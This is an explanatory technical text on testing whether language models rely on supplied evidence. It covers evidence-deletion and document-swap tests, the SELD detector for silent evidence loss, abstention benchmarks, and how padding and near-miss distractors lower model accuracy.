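1. Find the evidence set. Search for the answer and for other ways of writing it, then read the rest of the document for sentences that imply it.
2. Delete all of it. Some questions need two facts, such as who designed a bridge and where that person was born. Deleting one of the two is enough if nothing else in the document supplies it.
3. Repair broken references. Once the opening year has gone, "later that year" refers to nothing, so the ferry sentence could become "The ferry below it has closed." The original needs the same rewording, or the two versions will differ in more than the evidence.
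4. Confirm that nobody can recover the answer. Someone who doesn't already know it should try to find it in the remaining text.

The last step is harder than it sounds. For *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted parts of the evidence for factual claims and asked people whether the rest still settled each claim. They told the annotators to ignore anything they already knew, which was one of the hardest parts of the task. An invented bridge avoids this problem because annotators have no prior knowledge of it.

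In the same annotations, 223 of 1,200 sentence deletions failed because, in the annotators' judgment, enough evidence remained. In 67 of these cases the remaining text repeated the missing fact, and in the other 156 the deleted sentence had not mattered to the claim. The datasets' makers had marked all of these deleted sentences as evidence. Atanasova and colleagues picked the cases by how their models responded to the deletions, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Still, a builder can't assume that a sentence marked as evidence is the only evidence.

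Deleting a sentence also shortens the input and moves everything after it, and either change can affect the model's output. Bouke (2026) points this out in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, which removes each passage of a source in turn and measures how far this lowers the probability that a model assigns to a fixed sentence. The builder can account for these effects by comparing the result with that of a control edit, which deletes an equally long but irrelevant sentence, preferably from the same paragraph. Removing passages one at a time can also miss facts that are stated more than once, since a remaining copy still supports the answer. Bouke therefore also scores the sentence with no passages at all.

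### What an unchanged answer can mean

If the deletion looks complete but the model still gives its old answer, it may remember the fact from training, or it may have guessed from the wording of the question. It may also give that answer by default whenever it can't tell, or the document may still contain evidence that the builder overlooked. Three further tests help to separate these explanations, and the table shows whether the old answer should persist in each test.

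| Explanation | No document at all | Same deletion, invented fact | Document from another item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Persists | Disappears | Persists |
| Guess from the question | Persists | Persists | Usually persists |
| Remaining evidence | Disappears | Persists | Disappears |
| Default | Usually persists | Persists | Usually persists |

None of these tests separates a guess from a default. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) describes a case where the difference matters. A model was asked whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place, and it answered "No" both before and after the sentence giving Lang's birthplace was deleted. Two people picked at random usually come from different places, so "No" is a sensible guess. It might also be the model's default answer to any yes-or-no question it can't settle. Asking whether the two men were born in *different* places would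 help to decide, because a sensible guess should then be "Yes", while a fixed default would still be "No".

Leaving out the document is the easiest of the three tests. But Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on questions with documents has never seen a question alone. Its answer may then reflect the unusual input and reveal little about how the model treats normal ones. This objection is weaker for current chat models, because people often ask them questions without providing documents.

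Their alternative, the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, keeps the input complete. A program replaces the document with one from another item, chosen at random, so the right answer becomes "no answer" or its equivalent in the task. The test uses only items where the model first gave some other answer, since an original "no answer" should not change. The score is the percentage of answers that change, averaged over five random replacements per item.

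The replacement document must be unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped items by hand for each dataset and found that the assumed label was right in 92% to 100% of them. They dropped another dataset, SNLI, because the label was right in only 70%. Its sentences come from photo captions, and many mention "a man" or "a woman", so two unrelated captions often seem to describe the same person.

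A high score can also overstate how well a model uses evidence. If the Harlow question comes with a document about a cathedral, a model that only looks for the words "bridge" and "opened" will find neither and change its answer. A document saying that the Marlow bridge opened in 1948 makes a harder test. A model that answers 1948 has given the date for the wrong bridge, but the test would still count this as a success because the answer changed. A builder should therefore record the new answer as well as whether it differs from the old one.

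### A correlation in the data does not show reliance

Researchers often look for shortcuts by training a model on only part of each input. In MNLI, one of the datasets that Elazar and colleagues tested, the task is to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on the second sentences alone reached 61.7% accuracy, while always choosing the most common label gives 35.4%. The second sentences evidently contain clues to the label, but this result doesn't show whether ordinary models, trained on both sentences, use these clues and neglect the first sentence.

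The swap test shows that this doesn't follow. When the researchers replaced the first sentence of MNLI pairs, twelve ordinary models changed their answers in 47% to 82% of cases, so they did neglect that sentence to some extent. The clues were even stronger in reading comprehension, where models trained on part of the input beat always guessing the most common label by 32 to 71 percentage points across three datasets. Yet on SQuAD2.0, one of these datasets, ordinary models changed their answers in more than 97% of cases after a swap. A spurious correlation shows that the data contain a shortcut, but only a test of the full model can show whether the model uses it. For the same reason, the high score a model reached on a reading exercise without the passages doesn't prove that ordinary models ignored them.

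Accuracy on the ordinary test doesn't show whether a model uses the evidence either. GPT-3 became more accurate on MNLI when its prompt included worked examples, but the share of its answers that changed after a swap fell from 93% with no examples to 62% with three sets. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had seen the test items during training and memorized some of the labels.

### Which missing details models overlook

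Atanasova and colleagues were the first to study in detail what fact-checking models accept as enough evidence. They trained three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) to read a claim with evidence from Wikipedia and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. A program then removed a whole sentence from the evidence, or an optional part of one, such as an adverb, a number, part of a date or a subordinate clause, leaving the rest grammatical. The researchers deleted text rather than replacing it because any new word might itself influence the model. The swap test came from the opposite worry, about incomplete inputs, so a result that holds under both methods is more convincing than one that holds under only one.

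Missing adverbs were the hardest to detect. When people judged that removing an adverb had left too little evidence, the models detected this only 21% of the time, compared with 63% for missing parts of dates. One claim was that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without "heavily", the evidence shows only that he revised it. The names and the verb still match the claim, so a model that mostly compares words is likely to judge the evidence sufficient. A missing year is easier to detect, particularly when the claim includes a year.

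The three models also made many of the same mistakes. Atanasova and colleagues collected 1,000 cases in which all three judged the shortened evidence sufficient, and people judged it insufficient in 430 of them. When all three judged the evidence insufficient, they were right in 972 of 1,000 cases. Agreement among the models is therefore far more reliable for confirming that a deletion worked than for showing that it failed.

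The models did worst on HoVer, a dataset whose claims require facts from several articles. Of 200 sentence deletions that all three accepted there, 156 had removed something necessary. They did best on VitaminC, where the training data already contained pairs of slightly different evidence. These are small models from several years ago, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The spread between adverbs and dates is still a good reason to vary what a test removes, since a set that removes only years may overstate how well a model notices missing evidence.

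### SEL-Pairs and silent evidence loss

Many systems now compress long documents before a model reads them. A common safety check is to ask the same question with the full and the compressed document and accept the compression if the answers match. This check misses cases where compression removes the evidence but the answer stays the same. Lei and Liu call this *silent evidence loss* and built SEL-Pairs to measure it.

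The main test uses 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA. For each question, one edit deletes a sentence that the dataset marks as supporting the answer. The control edit deletes a non-supporting sentence from the same paragraph. The two deleted sentences have the same number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads. Some questions had no suitable control sentence, so each of the four models, which have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, received 985 to 1,186 of the questions.

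In the data that Lei and Liu used to develop the method, neither deletion changed the answer in 63% to 78% of pairs. An answer check would have passed all of these compressions. Each edit deleted only one supporting sentence, not the whole evidence set, so the models did not necessarily ignore the evidence that often. A text search of the 4,459 pairs in the main test indicates how much evidence may have remained. The deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of a name linking the facts in 1,588 pairs, but not in 1,301. The search was inconclusive for the other 1,570.

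Memory seems to explain few of the unchanged answers. Lei and Liu took 751 pairs in which the answer stayed the same after the only mention was removed from the document, then asked the questions with no document. The models answered correctly in 87 cases. But this check counts only correct answers, so it misses cases where a model has memorized a wrong answer and gives it with or without the document.

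A third dataset, MuSiQue, comes closer to a complete deletion because it includes an officially unanswerable version of the documents for each question. Models that had answered a question correctly from the full documents gave the same answer from the unanswerable version 18.3% to 22.4% of the time. Some of these items may be mislabeled, since MuSiQue's creators checked 50 items by hand and agreed with the official labels on 45. Lei and Liu made a control version that kept every key paragraph and was exactly as long as the unanswerable one. Answers that stayed the same across the original, unanswerable and control versions were usually wrong, with only 15% to 29% correct.

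### A detector that looks beyond the answer

To detect silent loss, Lei and Liu use more of the model's output than its answer. Before a model writes the first token of an answer, it assigns a log-probability to every token in its vocabulary. Take the list of these values for the original document and subtract its average from every entry, which gives o. Do the same for the shortened document to get x. The detector's score, SELD, is

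SELD = 1 − (x · o) / (‖x‖ ‖o‖)

Here x · o is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of x. The score is one minus the Pearson correlation between the two lists. It is zero if the model keeps all possible tokens in the same order with the same relative spacing, even if its overall confidence has changed. The table shows values for an invented model with only four possible answers, after subtracting the averages.

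| Possible answer | Original | Control sentence deleted | Evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1932 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1948 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| 1850 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| **SELD** | | 0 | 0.29 |

The model answers 1931 every time. After the control deletion, every value is half as large but the pattern is the same, so the score is zero. After the evidence deletion, 1932 and 1850 have swapped places. The evidence no longer favours years close to 1931, so the score is above zero even though the answer is the same. Real scores are much smaller. For Lang and Goss, deleting the birthplace gave a score of 0.00335, and deleting the control sentence gave 0.00091.

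Lei and Liu then took only the pairs with unchanged answers and counted how often each method gave the evidence deletion a higher score than its control. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. SELD did it in 82.7% of pairs, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) in 70.3%, and the drop in the probability of the original answer in 53.9%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives most weight to the most likely tokens, whose probabilities barely change when the answer stays the same. Leaving out the 1,000 most likely tokens made no noticeable difference to SELD, so the useful signal lies mainly among answers the model would almost never give.

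A separate program judged which of the deleted sentences was more relevant, seeing only those sentences and the question. It was right in 75.7% of pairs, 7 points below SELD's 82.7%. Much of the ranking therefore requires no access to the model's probabilities.

Lei and Liu also tested SELD on documents that a compression program had cut to half their length. They removed either supporting words or an equal number of others, and SELD ranked the loss of supporting words higher in 83.2% of cases, against 74.4% for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But on ordinary compressed outputs, which differ in many ways at once, neither method did much better than chance at identifying which had kept more of the evidence. SELD can help a builder decide which of two equally long cuts removed evidence, but a single score can't establish that a document is insufficient. SELD also requires the model's full list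 of probabilities, which is available for open-weight models but not for many commercial ones.

### Do models abstain when the evidence has gone?

A detector is useful because models seldom indicate when evidence is missing. In *Sufficient Context* (2025), Joren and colleagues sorted questions by whether the supplied text was enough to answer them. Their main finding, as summarized in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), was that models often answered even when the text was not enough. Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention across many datasets for AbstentionBench (2025) and concluded that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Training can make this worse, as the fall in abstention after distillation showed.

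One part of AbstentionBench removes the whole problem statement from arithmetic questions, leaving only the final question. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used a finer test that removes one necessary piece and keeps everything else. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new sentences.

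Their *Question Damage Score* estimates what each example contributes by counting the questions whose text or official answer contains a word found only in that example. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is", and two questions depend on it. Deleting that example should therefore make both unanswerable. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero.

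The score is a rough approximation because it treats every word as a unit, while in many languages a solver can build an unseen word from parts that occur elsewhere. To check the score, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring example in each puzzle and asked three language models whether the official answers still followed. The models judged between 23 and 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles unsolvable. The score may therefore exaggerate the damage, and a model that keeps answering may sometimes be right to do so.

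The same three models then attempted the puzzles, with instructions to use only the information given and to write "N/A" for any question they could not answer. The table shows the number of puzzles, out of 53, on which each model abstained or returned nothing. The numbers in brackets are for puzzles that the model had answered when they were intact.

| Model | Intact | Random example deleted | Highest-scoring example deleted |
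|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 15 (10) | 15 (11) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 (0) | 4 (2) |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly responded to the deletions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained more often, but deleting evidence did not consistently make it abstain. It abstained on 11 puzzles that it had answered when they were intact, but of the 13 intact puzzles on which it had abstained, it answered 9 after their most important example was deleted. Deleting a random example had almost the same effect as deleting the most important one. Random deletions can also remove necessary words, so they are a weaker control than the matched sentences in SEL-Pairs. Even so, these abstentions look more like variation between runs than a response to missing evidence. Running the intact puzzles twice would have shown how large that variation is.

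Even with every example removed, GPT-5.4 abstained on only 10 puzzles, Claude on 4 and Gemini on none. The models still got 15% to 27% of the answers right, which shows that they weren't following the instruction to use only what they were given. The right answers don't prove that the models had memorized the puzzles, because the puzzles include Swedish, Welsh and Turkish, which a model may already know.

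Majmudar and Filatova also highlight seven puzzles on which Gemini scored higher after the removal of an example it had labelled essential. On a Cherokee puzzle, for instance, its score rose from 70% to 90%. They find these rises hard to reconcile with reasoning from the examples. A simpler possible explanation is that Gemini did better by chance on questions the deletion didn't affect. A deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions, and each model attempted each version only once.

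### Questions that the document partly covers

Real documents often answer only part of a question. Mohammadi tested this with three-part questions. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, when the reference material covers only the first two. The model should answer those two from the material and say that it can't answer the third. A single score for the whole reply wouldn't show whether it had done this. Joren and colleagues used one label per question and counted partly sufficient text as insufficient.

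The test has 30 cases, and in many of them the material suggests a conclusion it doesn't support. In one, the material states that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but not what the surcharge buys. A reader might easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

Given the material without instructions on how to use it, two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the missing parts, respectively. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say so when it did not cover something. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. The high rates therefore reflect how the models behave when they haven't been told to stay within the material, so a removal test needs such an instruction.

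The models solving the puzzles were given a similar instruction but mostly didn't follow it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the gap is harder to notice in a puzzle. A model can easily detect that a page about degrees and English tests never mentions averages, but it has to work through most of a translation before it can detect that a word is missing. If this is right, a test that removes only whole topics will overstate how well a model notices a single missing fact. Builders should include both kinds of gap.

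The instruction did not stop the models from overstating what the material said, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, 2% of its own answers on covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added claim, compared with 17% and 19% with a stronger judge. Mohammadi describes the work as a pilot, and its size and uncertain judging make the exact rates provisional. But the fall from 71% to 0% is too large for a change of judge to explain, and with the stronger judge, it was from 85% to 2%.

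### Refusing when the evidence suffices

A model that always abstains would get a perfect score on a test made only of documents without the evidence. Including the original documents prevents this, because abstaining on them is an error. Suppose one model abstains on 95 of 100 documents with the evidence removed and on 40 of the 100 originals, while another abstains on 80 and 3, respectively. The first model scores higher on the documents with the evidence removed. But if a pair counts as a success only when the model answers the original and abstains after the removal, the first model succeeds on at most 60 pairs and the second on at least 77.

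The two errors tend to trade off. Of the three fact-checking models that Atanasova and colleagues trained, ALBERT was best at noticing missing evidence and worst at recognizing when the evidence was enough, while BERT was the opposite. In Mohammadi's test, the added instruction made Llama 3.1 8B withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material covered, up from 1%. It caused no such increase in Claude Haiku 4.5, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no answer for 13 of the 53 intact puzzles, although the examples contained everything it needed. The puzzles were hard, and a model may write "N/A" because it can't solve one rather than because it misjudged the evidence. To tell these apart, a builder can let the model write either "the document does not say" or "I could not work it out".

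The control deletion, which removes the sentence about the steel deck from the Harlow document, also helps here. If a model answers from the full document but abstains after this deletion, it has reacted to a cut that removed no evidence. Without the control, its abstention after the evidence is deleted would look like careful reading.

Some automatic scoring methods penalize correct abstentions. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, a widely used program that measures what share of a reply's statements the source supports. It gave less than full marks to all twenty replies in a hand-checked sample, including five with no unsupported claims. This was partly because it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A builder who selected models by that score would favour those that make up a plausible answer over those that admit they don't have the information.

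## Padding the input with text that does not matter

Padding the Harlow bridge document leaves the evidence in place, so the right answer is still 1931. But padding changes several things at once, and any of them can lower a model's accuracy.

Researchers first used long padding to test whether models could find a fact. In Greg Kamradt's 2023 "needle in a haystack" test, a model had to find a short passage in a long, unrelated text. FLenQA, a 2024 dataset by Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, tested reasoning by surrounding short logic problems with irrelevant text. "Lost in the Middle", published by Liu and colleagues in the same year, found that models used information at the start and end of a long input better than information in the middle. Length and position both seemed to matter, and later studies have tried to separate their effects.

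### What padding changes besides length

A test might use 100 questions like the one about the Harlow bridge, each placed after its short document. Padding before the document moves the evidence away from the start of the input, and padding after it moves the evidence away from the question. The two amounts add up to the total padding, so changing any one of these three quantities changes at least one of the others. A builder can still hold each one constant in turn while varying the other two. The table gives invented numbers of correct answers for such a test, with the same padding sentences in every column.

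| Total padding | All before the document | Half before, half after | All between document and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 2,000 tokens | 95 | 93 | 94 |
| 8,000 tokens | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| 32,000 tokens | 88 | 73 | 80 |

When all the padding comes before the document, the evidence stays next to the question, so distance can't explain the loss of 8 answers at 32,000 tokens. Moving the same padding after the document loses another 8 answers, although the input stays the same length. The middle layout loses the most answers, 23, even though its evidence is closer to the question than in the last column, so distance can't be the whole reason either. Someone who tested only the middle layout would attribute all 23 lost answers to length.

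The builder can vary the number of competing passages while keeping the length fixed. For example, if 8,000 tokens of padding consist of 80 passages of 100 tokens each, the builder can replace 1, 8 or 40 of them with passages that give the opening years of other bridges, such as 1948 for the Marlow bridge. The builder can also vary the topic separately. Padding about the road surface is closer to the question's topic than padding about beekeeping, but neither contains an opening year that a model could confuse with 1931.

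The Harlow document itself should stay in one piece in every version, so that "It opened in 1931" still clearly refers to the bridge.

### Choosing the padding

The choice of material determines what a loss of accuracy can reveal.

| Padding | Example for the bridge | What it tests | How easily a model can discard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Thousands of spaces | Length and distance with almost no content | Very easily, though the input is odd |
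| Repeated text | "The grass is green. The sky is blue." over and over | Length and distance with ordinary words | Very easily |
| Unrelated prose | Scenes from Shakespeare | Distraction by varied text | Easily, by topic or style |
| Text on the same topic | The road surface and the verges | Finding one fact within a subject | Only by reading it |
| Near-miss distractors | Other bridges and their opening years | Telling evidence from text that resembles it | Only by checking which bridge each passage describes |

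Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, compared three of these materials at lengths from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They hid a passage containing the answer among distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each and shuffled them all. The distractors were repetitions of a filler text about grass and sky, random passages from Wikipedia, or near-misses. To get the near-misses, they used a search program to retrieve passages for the question, and GPT-4o-mini removed any that contained the answer. The table shows accuracy on 200 questions from the standard Natural Questions set at the shortest and longest inputs.

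| Model | Repeated text | Random passages | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% → 87.0% | 88.5% → 82.5% | 82.5% → 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% → 68.0% | 78.5% → 44.5% | 74.0% → 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0% → 91.5% | 94.0% → 91.5% | 88.0% → 77.5% |

Padding with near-misses lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score by over 20 points, an effect that a test with repeated text would almost entirely miss. The effect of padding also depends on the questions. On HotpotQA's multi-paragraph questions, random passages alone lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's score by 16 points between the shortest and longest inputs, while repeated text did not lower it.

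Unrelated prose is also weak padding because a model may recognize it by its style and ignore it. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) removes this clue by generating the evidence and the distractors from the same grammar. Each item has 8 to 2,048 simple sentences, such as "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy", followed by a claim such as "Mary is not rich". The model must identify the sentences that together contradict the claim.

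Distractors this similar to the evidence could easily change the right answer. Sileo therefore used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical consequences, to remove sentences until no contradictions remained among the rest. The program then deleted each piece of evidence in turn, and Sileo kept an item only if every deletion removed the contradiction. This rules out hidden restatements of the evidence, which spoil many deletion tests. The shorter versions contain the same evidence with fewer distractors, so the logic is equally hard at every length.

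Sileo tested three models from 2024 that could find a "needle" almost perfectly in at least 32,000 tokens. Their ability to find sentences that contradict a claim was already deteriorating at 128 sentences, or about 1,600 tokens. When the contradiction depended on two sentences, none scored above 20% at 1,024 sentences. Padding with sentences from Paul Graham's essays made the task easier and made Gemini 1.5 Flash's clear lead over the other two much harder to see. In the harder version, Gemini's wrong choices often shared a word with the claim. For the claim that Marvin is a formal European, it chose "Michelle and Marvin hate each other" over "Marvin is not curious, not formal".

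Generating data with this much control took 12 days on 52 processor threads, and the method works only for simplified English that a program can translate into logic. For most sets, a builder will have to use near-misses like those of Gao and colleagues and check by other means that the label stays correct.

### When a model can recite the evidence but not use it

A model may fail on a padded input because it couldn't find the evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by asking models to recite the evidence and the question word for word, counting any difference from the original as a failure. They ran this check separately from the task, on the same padded problems.

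One study split each problem into evidence and a question, and put the padding between them. The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed numbers, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without padding, but its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. On the addition task, 7,500 tokens of padding reduced its accuracy from 96% to 37%, while the share of problems it could recite exactly fell only from 100% to 92%.

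The recitation check doesn't rule out failed retrieval in every case. At 30,000 tokens, close to Mistral-7B's limit of 32,000, the model's score for reciting the MMLU problems fell by 28.9 points. Its accuracy fell by less, so failed retrieval could explain the drop in accuracy.

Du and colleagues next replaced the essays with spaces. In another condition they *masked* the padding, blocking the model from attending to it. The model could then use only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the two were still 30,000 positions apart. Finally, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. The table shows the accuracy lost at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points.

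| Model and task | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked padding between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B, sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
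| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Essays usually lowered accuracy more than spaces did, so the content of the padding matters. But every condition, including those with no added text to read, lowered accuracy on every task. In one published failure, the model was given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces. It wrote that x2 equals 100, then three steps later wrote that it did not have the value of x2. Without the spaces, it correctly answered 146.

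Each experiment ran only once, so small differences in the table may be chance. Results for larger commercial models are much less consistent. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (called 3.7 in the paper's text) lost 6.0 points on GSM8K but fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may often have failed to answer in the required form. Its published figures for the sums and HumanEval are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on these commercial models, because they sometimes refused to recite, so perfect retrieval is established only for the smaller models.

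A remedy based on the recitation check has the model first copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only that evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no padding, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain probably has nothing to do with length. GPT-4o improved by up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-input test.

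The remedy depends on the model copying the evidence accurately. Du and colleagues left the small open models out of the RULER comparison because they often failed to retrieve the evidence, and their results were then worse than when they answered directly. In a set of padded pairs, the copied evidence also shows whether a wrong answer followed from a bad copy.

### Padding shortens the reasoning

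Du and colleagues tested models from before most models wrote long reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested newer models that do. Their prompts contained 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays labelled as old data, then a line marking where the old data ended, and finally the problem. The table shows the results on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad mathematics problems.

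| Model | Accuracy, alone → padded | Average reasoning tokens, alone → padded |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 29,615 → 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | 23,090 → 19,879 |

All five models reasoned less about the same problems. The more a model cut its reasoning, the more accuracy it lost, from gpt-oss-120b, which cut it by half, to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which cut it by 14%. Five models are too few to establish a rule. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two rankings match less closely, but gpt-oss-120b again cut its reasoning most and lost the most accuracy, falling from 78.3% to 57.6%.

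Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each with and without padding, using Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, to see which problems padding affected most. They grouped the problems by how often each model solved them without padding. Padding lowered the solve rate mainly on the medium and hard problems. A question as easy as what year the Harlow bridge opened would therefore probably not reveal the effect, so a padded set needs some questions that the model can answer only after substantial reasoning.

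Padding mostly shortens the checking that models do after a first answer. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12.4% sooner with padding, but its reasoning after that point was 36.1% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues then took traces written with padding, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue them with and without padding. These continuations form a counterfactual pair because the problem and the reasoning so far were identical. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without padding and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding. When asked instead to rate its confidence in the unfinished solution, the model gave the highest rating to 41.2% of these traces without padding and 85.4% with it.

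Recognising the padding as irrelevant did not prevent these effects. Where Qwen3-32B mentioned the plays at all in its traces, it dismissed them in a sentence. Scores were almost the same when the padding was olympiad lemmas and their proofs instead of Shakespeare (63.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 68.0% for Qwen3.5-27B). Even a few hundred tokens of padding shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on the easier problems, so a test should include very short padding as well as long padding. Otherwise an effect of adding any text at all will look like an effect of length.

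### Why a few near-misses do most of the damage

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the length fixed and changed only the share of near-misses. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.0% of the Natural Questions correctly when the padding was all repeated text. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% when a tenth of the padding was near-misses, and to 62.0% when all of it was. More than half of the drop came from the first tenth, and the pattern was similar for most of the models and question sets they tried.

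They explain it by how models distribute *attention*. When a model produces a word, it gives every token in the input a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A token's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so a small difference in scores makes a large difference in weights. Suppose there are N distractor passages, each as long as the passage with the answer, and a share p of them are near-misses. Leaving out the question and the instructions, the share of attention that goes to the right passage is roughly

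1 / (1 + N[(1 − p)e^(−Δe) + p·e^(−Δh)])

Here Δe is how far easy padding scores below the right passage, and Δh is the same gap for near-misses. Gao and colleagues measured these gaps in the few attention components of Llama-3.1-8B that locate information, and found that Δe was about 7 to 10 and Δh about 2 to 3. On average, a token in a near-miss received about 340 times the weight of a token in the repeated text.

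The table shows the formula's result for 1,000 distractors, with Δe = 8.5 and Δh = 2.7, next to the accuracy that Gao and colleagues measured.

| Share of near-misses | Attention on the right passage, by the formula | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 13% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 4% | 66.0% |
| 100% | 1.5% | 62.0% |

The formula reproduces the steep start and the flat end, but accuracy falls far less than attention. The model still answers most questions correctly when, by the formula, the right passage gets only 1.5% of the model's attention, so attention shares can't be read as predictions of accuracy.

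Most of the change in the curve happens below 10% near-misses, so comparing 40% with 80% will reveal almost nothing. Padded pairs should use levels that are closely spaced near zero, for example 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%.

The same curve is relevant to filtering, the common practice of removing misleading passages before a model reads the rest. Filtering also shortens the input, so Gao and colleagues separated the two effects. One series began with 80% near-misses and 20% random passages and removed only near-misses. The other began with the opposite mixture and removed only random passages. Both reduced the input from 131,000 tokens to 27,000. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until the input reached 47,000 tokens, so the gain up to that point came from shortening the input, not from which passages were removed. Removing near-misses had a clear advantage only at the end, when they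 made up 3% of the remaining passages. The curves were also nearly identical when the input shrank with near-misses held at 20%, 50% or 80%.

### Testing the explanations against each other

Failed retrieval explains much of the error when the distractors resemble the evidence. The whole task in Logic Haystacks is to find the right sentences, and the models named wrong ones. Failed retrieval explains much less when the padding is blank or obviously irrelevant. Rodionov and colleagues put the problem after the padding and found no sign in Qwen3-32B's traces that it had misunderstood the question. Du and colleagues' recitation check also suggests that retrieval isn't the main cause, but it shows only that a model can copy the evidence when asked, and the model may still fail to retrieve it while solving the problem.

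The position of the evidence explains part of the loss on some tasks and very little on others. When Du and colleagues moved the evidence next to the question, Llama-3.1-8B's loss on the sums fell from 48 points to 20, and Mistral-7B's loss on GSM8K fell from 30.0 to 7.9. Llama-3.1-8B's loss on MMLU hardly changed. Du and colleagues conclude that length does harm wherever the evidence is placed. The remaining losses are consistent with this, but the conclusion understates how much smaller some of them became. They don't report a test with masked padding placed before the evidence. That would keep the evidence close to the question and give the model nothing extra to attend to, so any loss would have to come from length itself.

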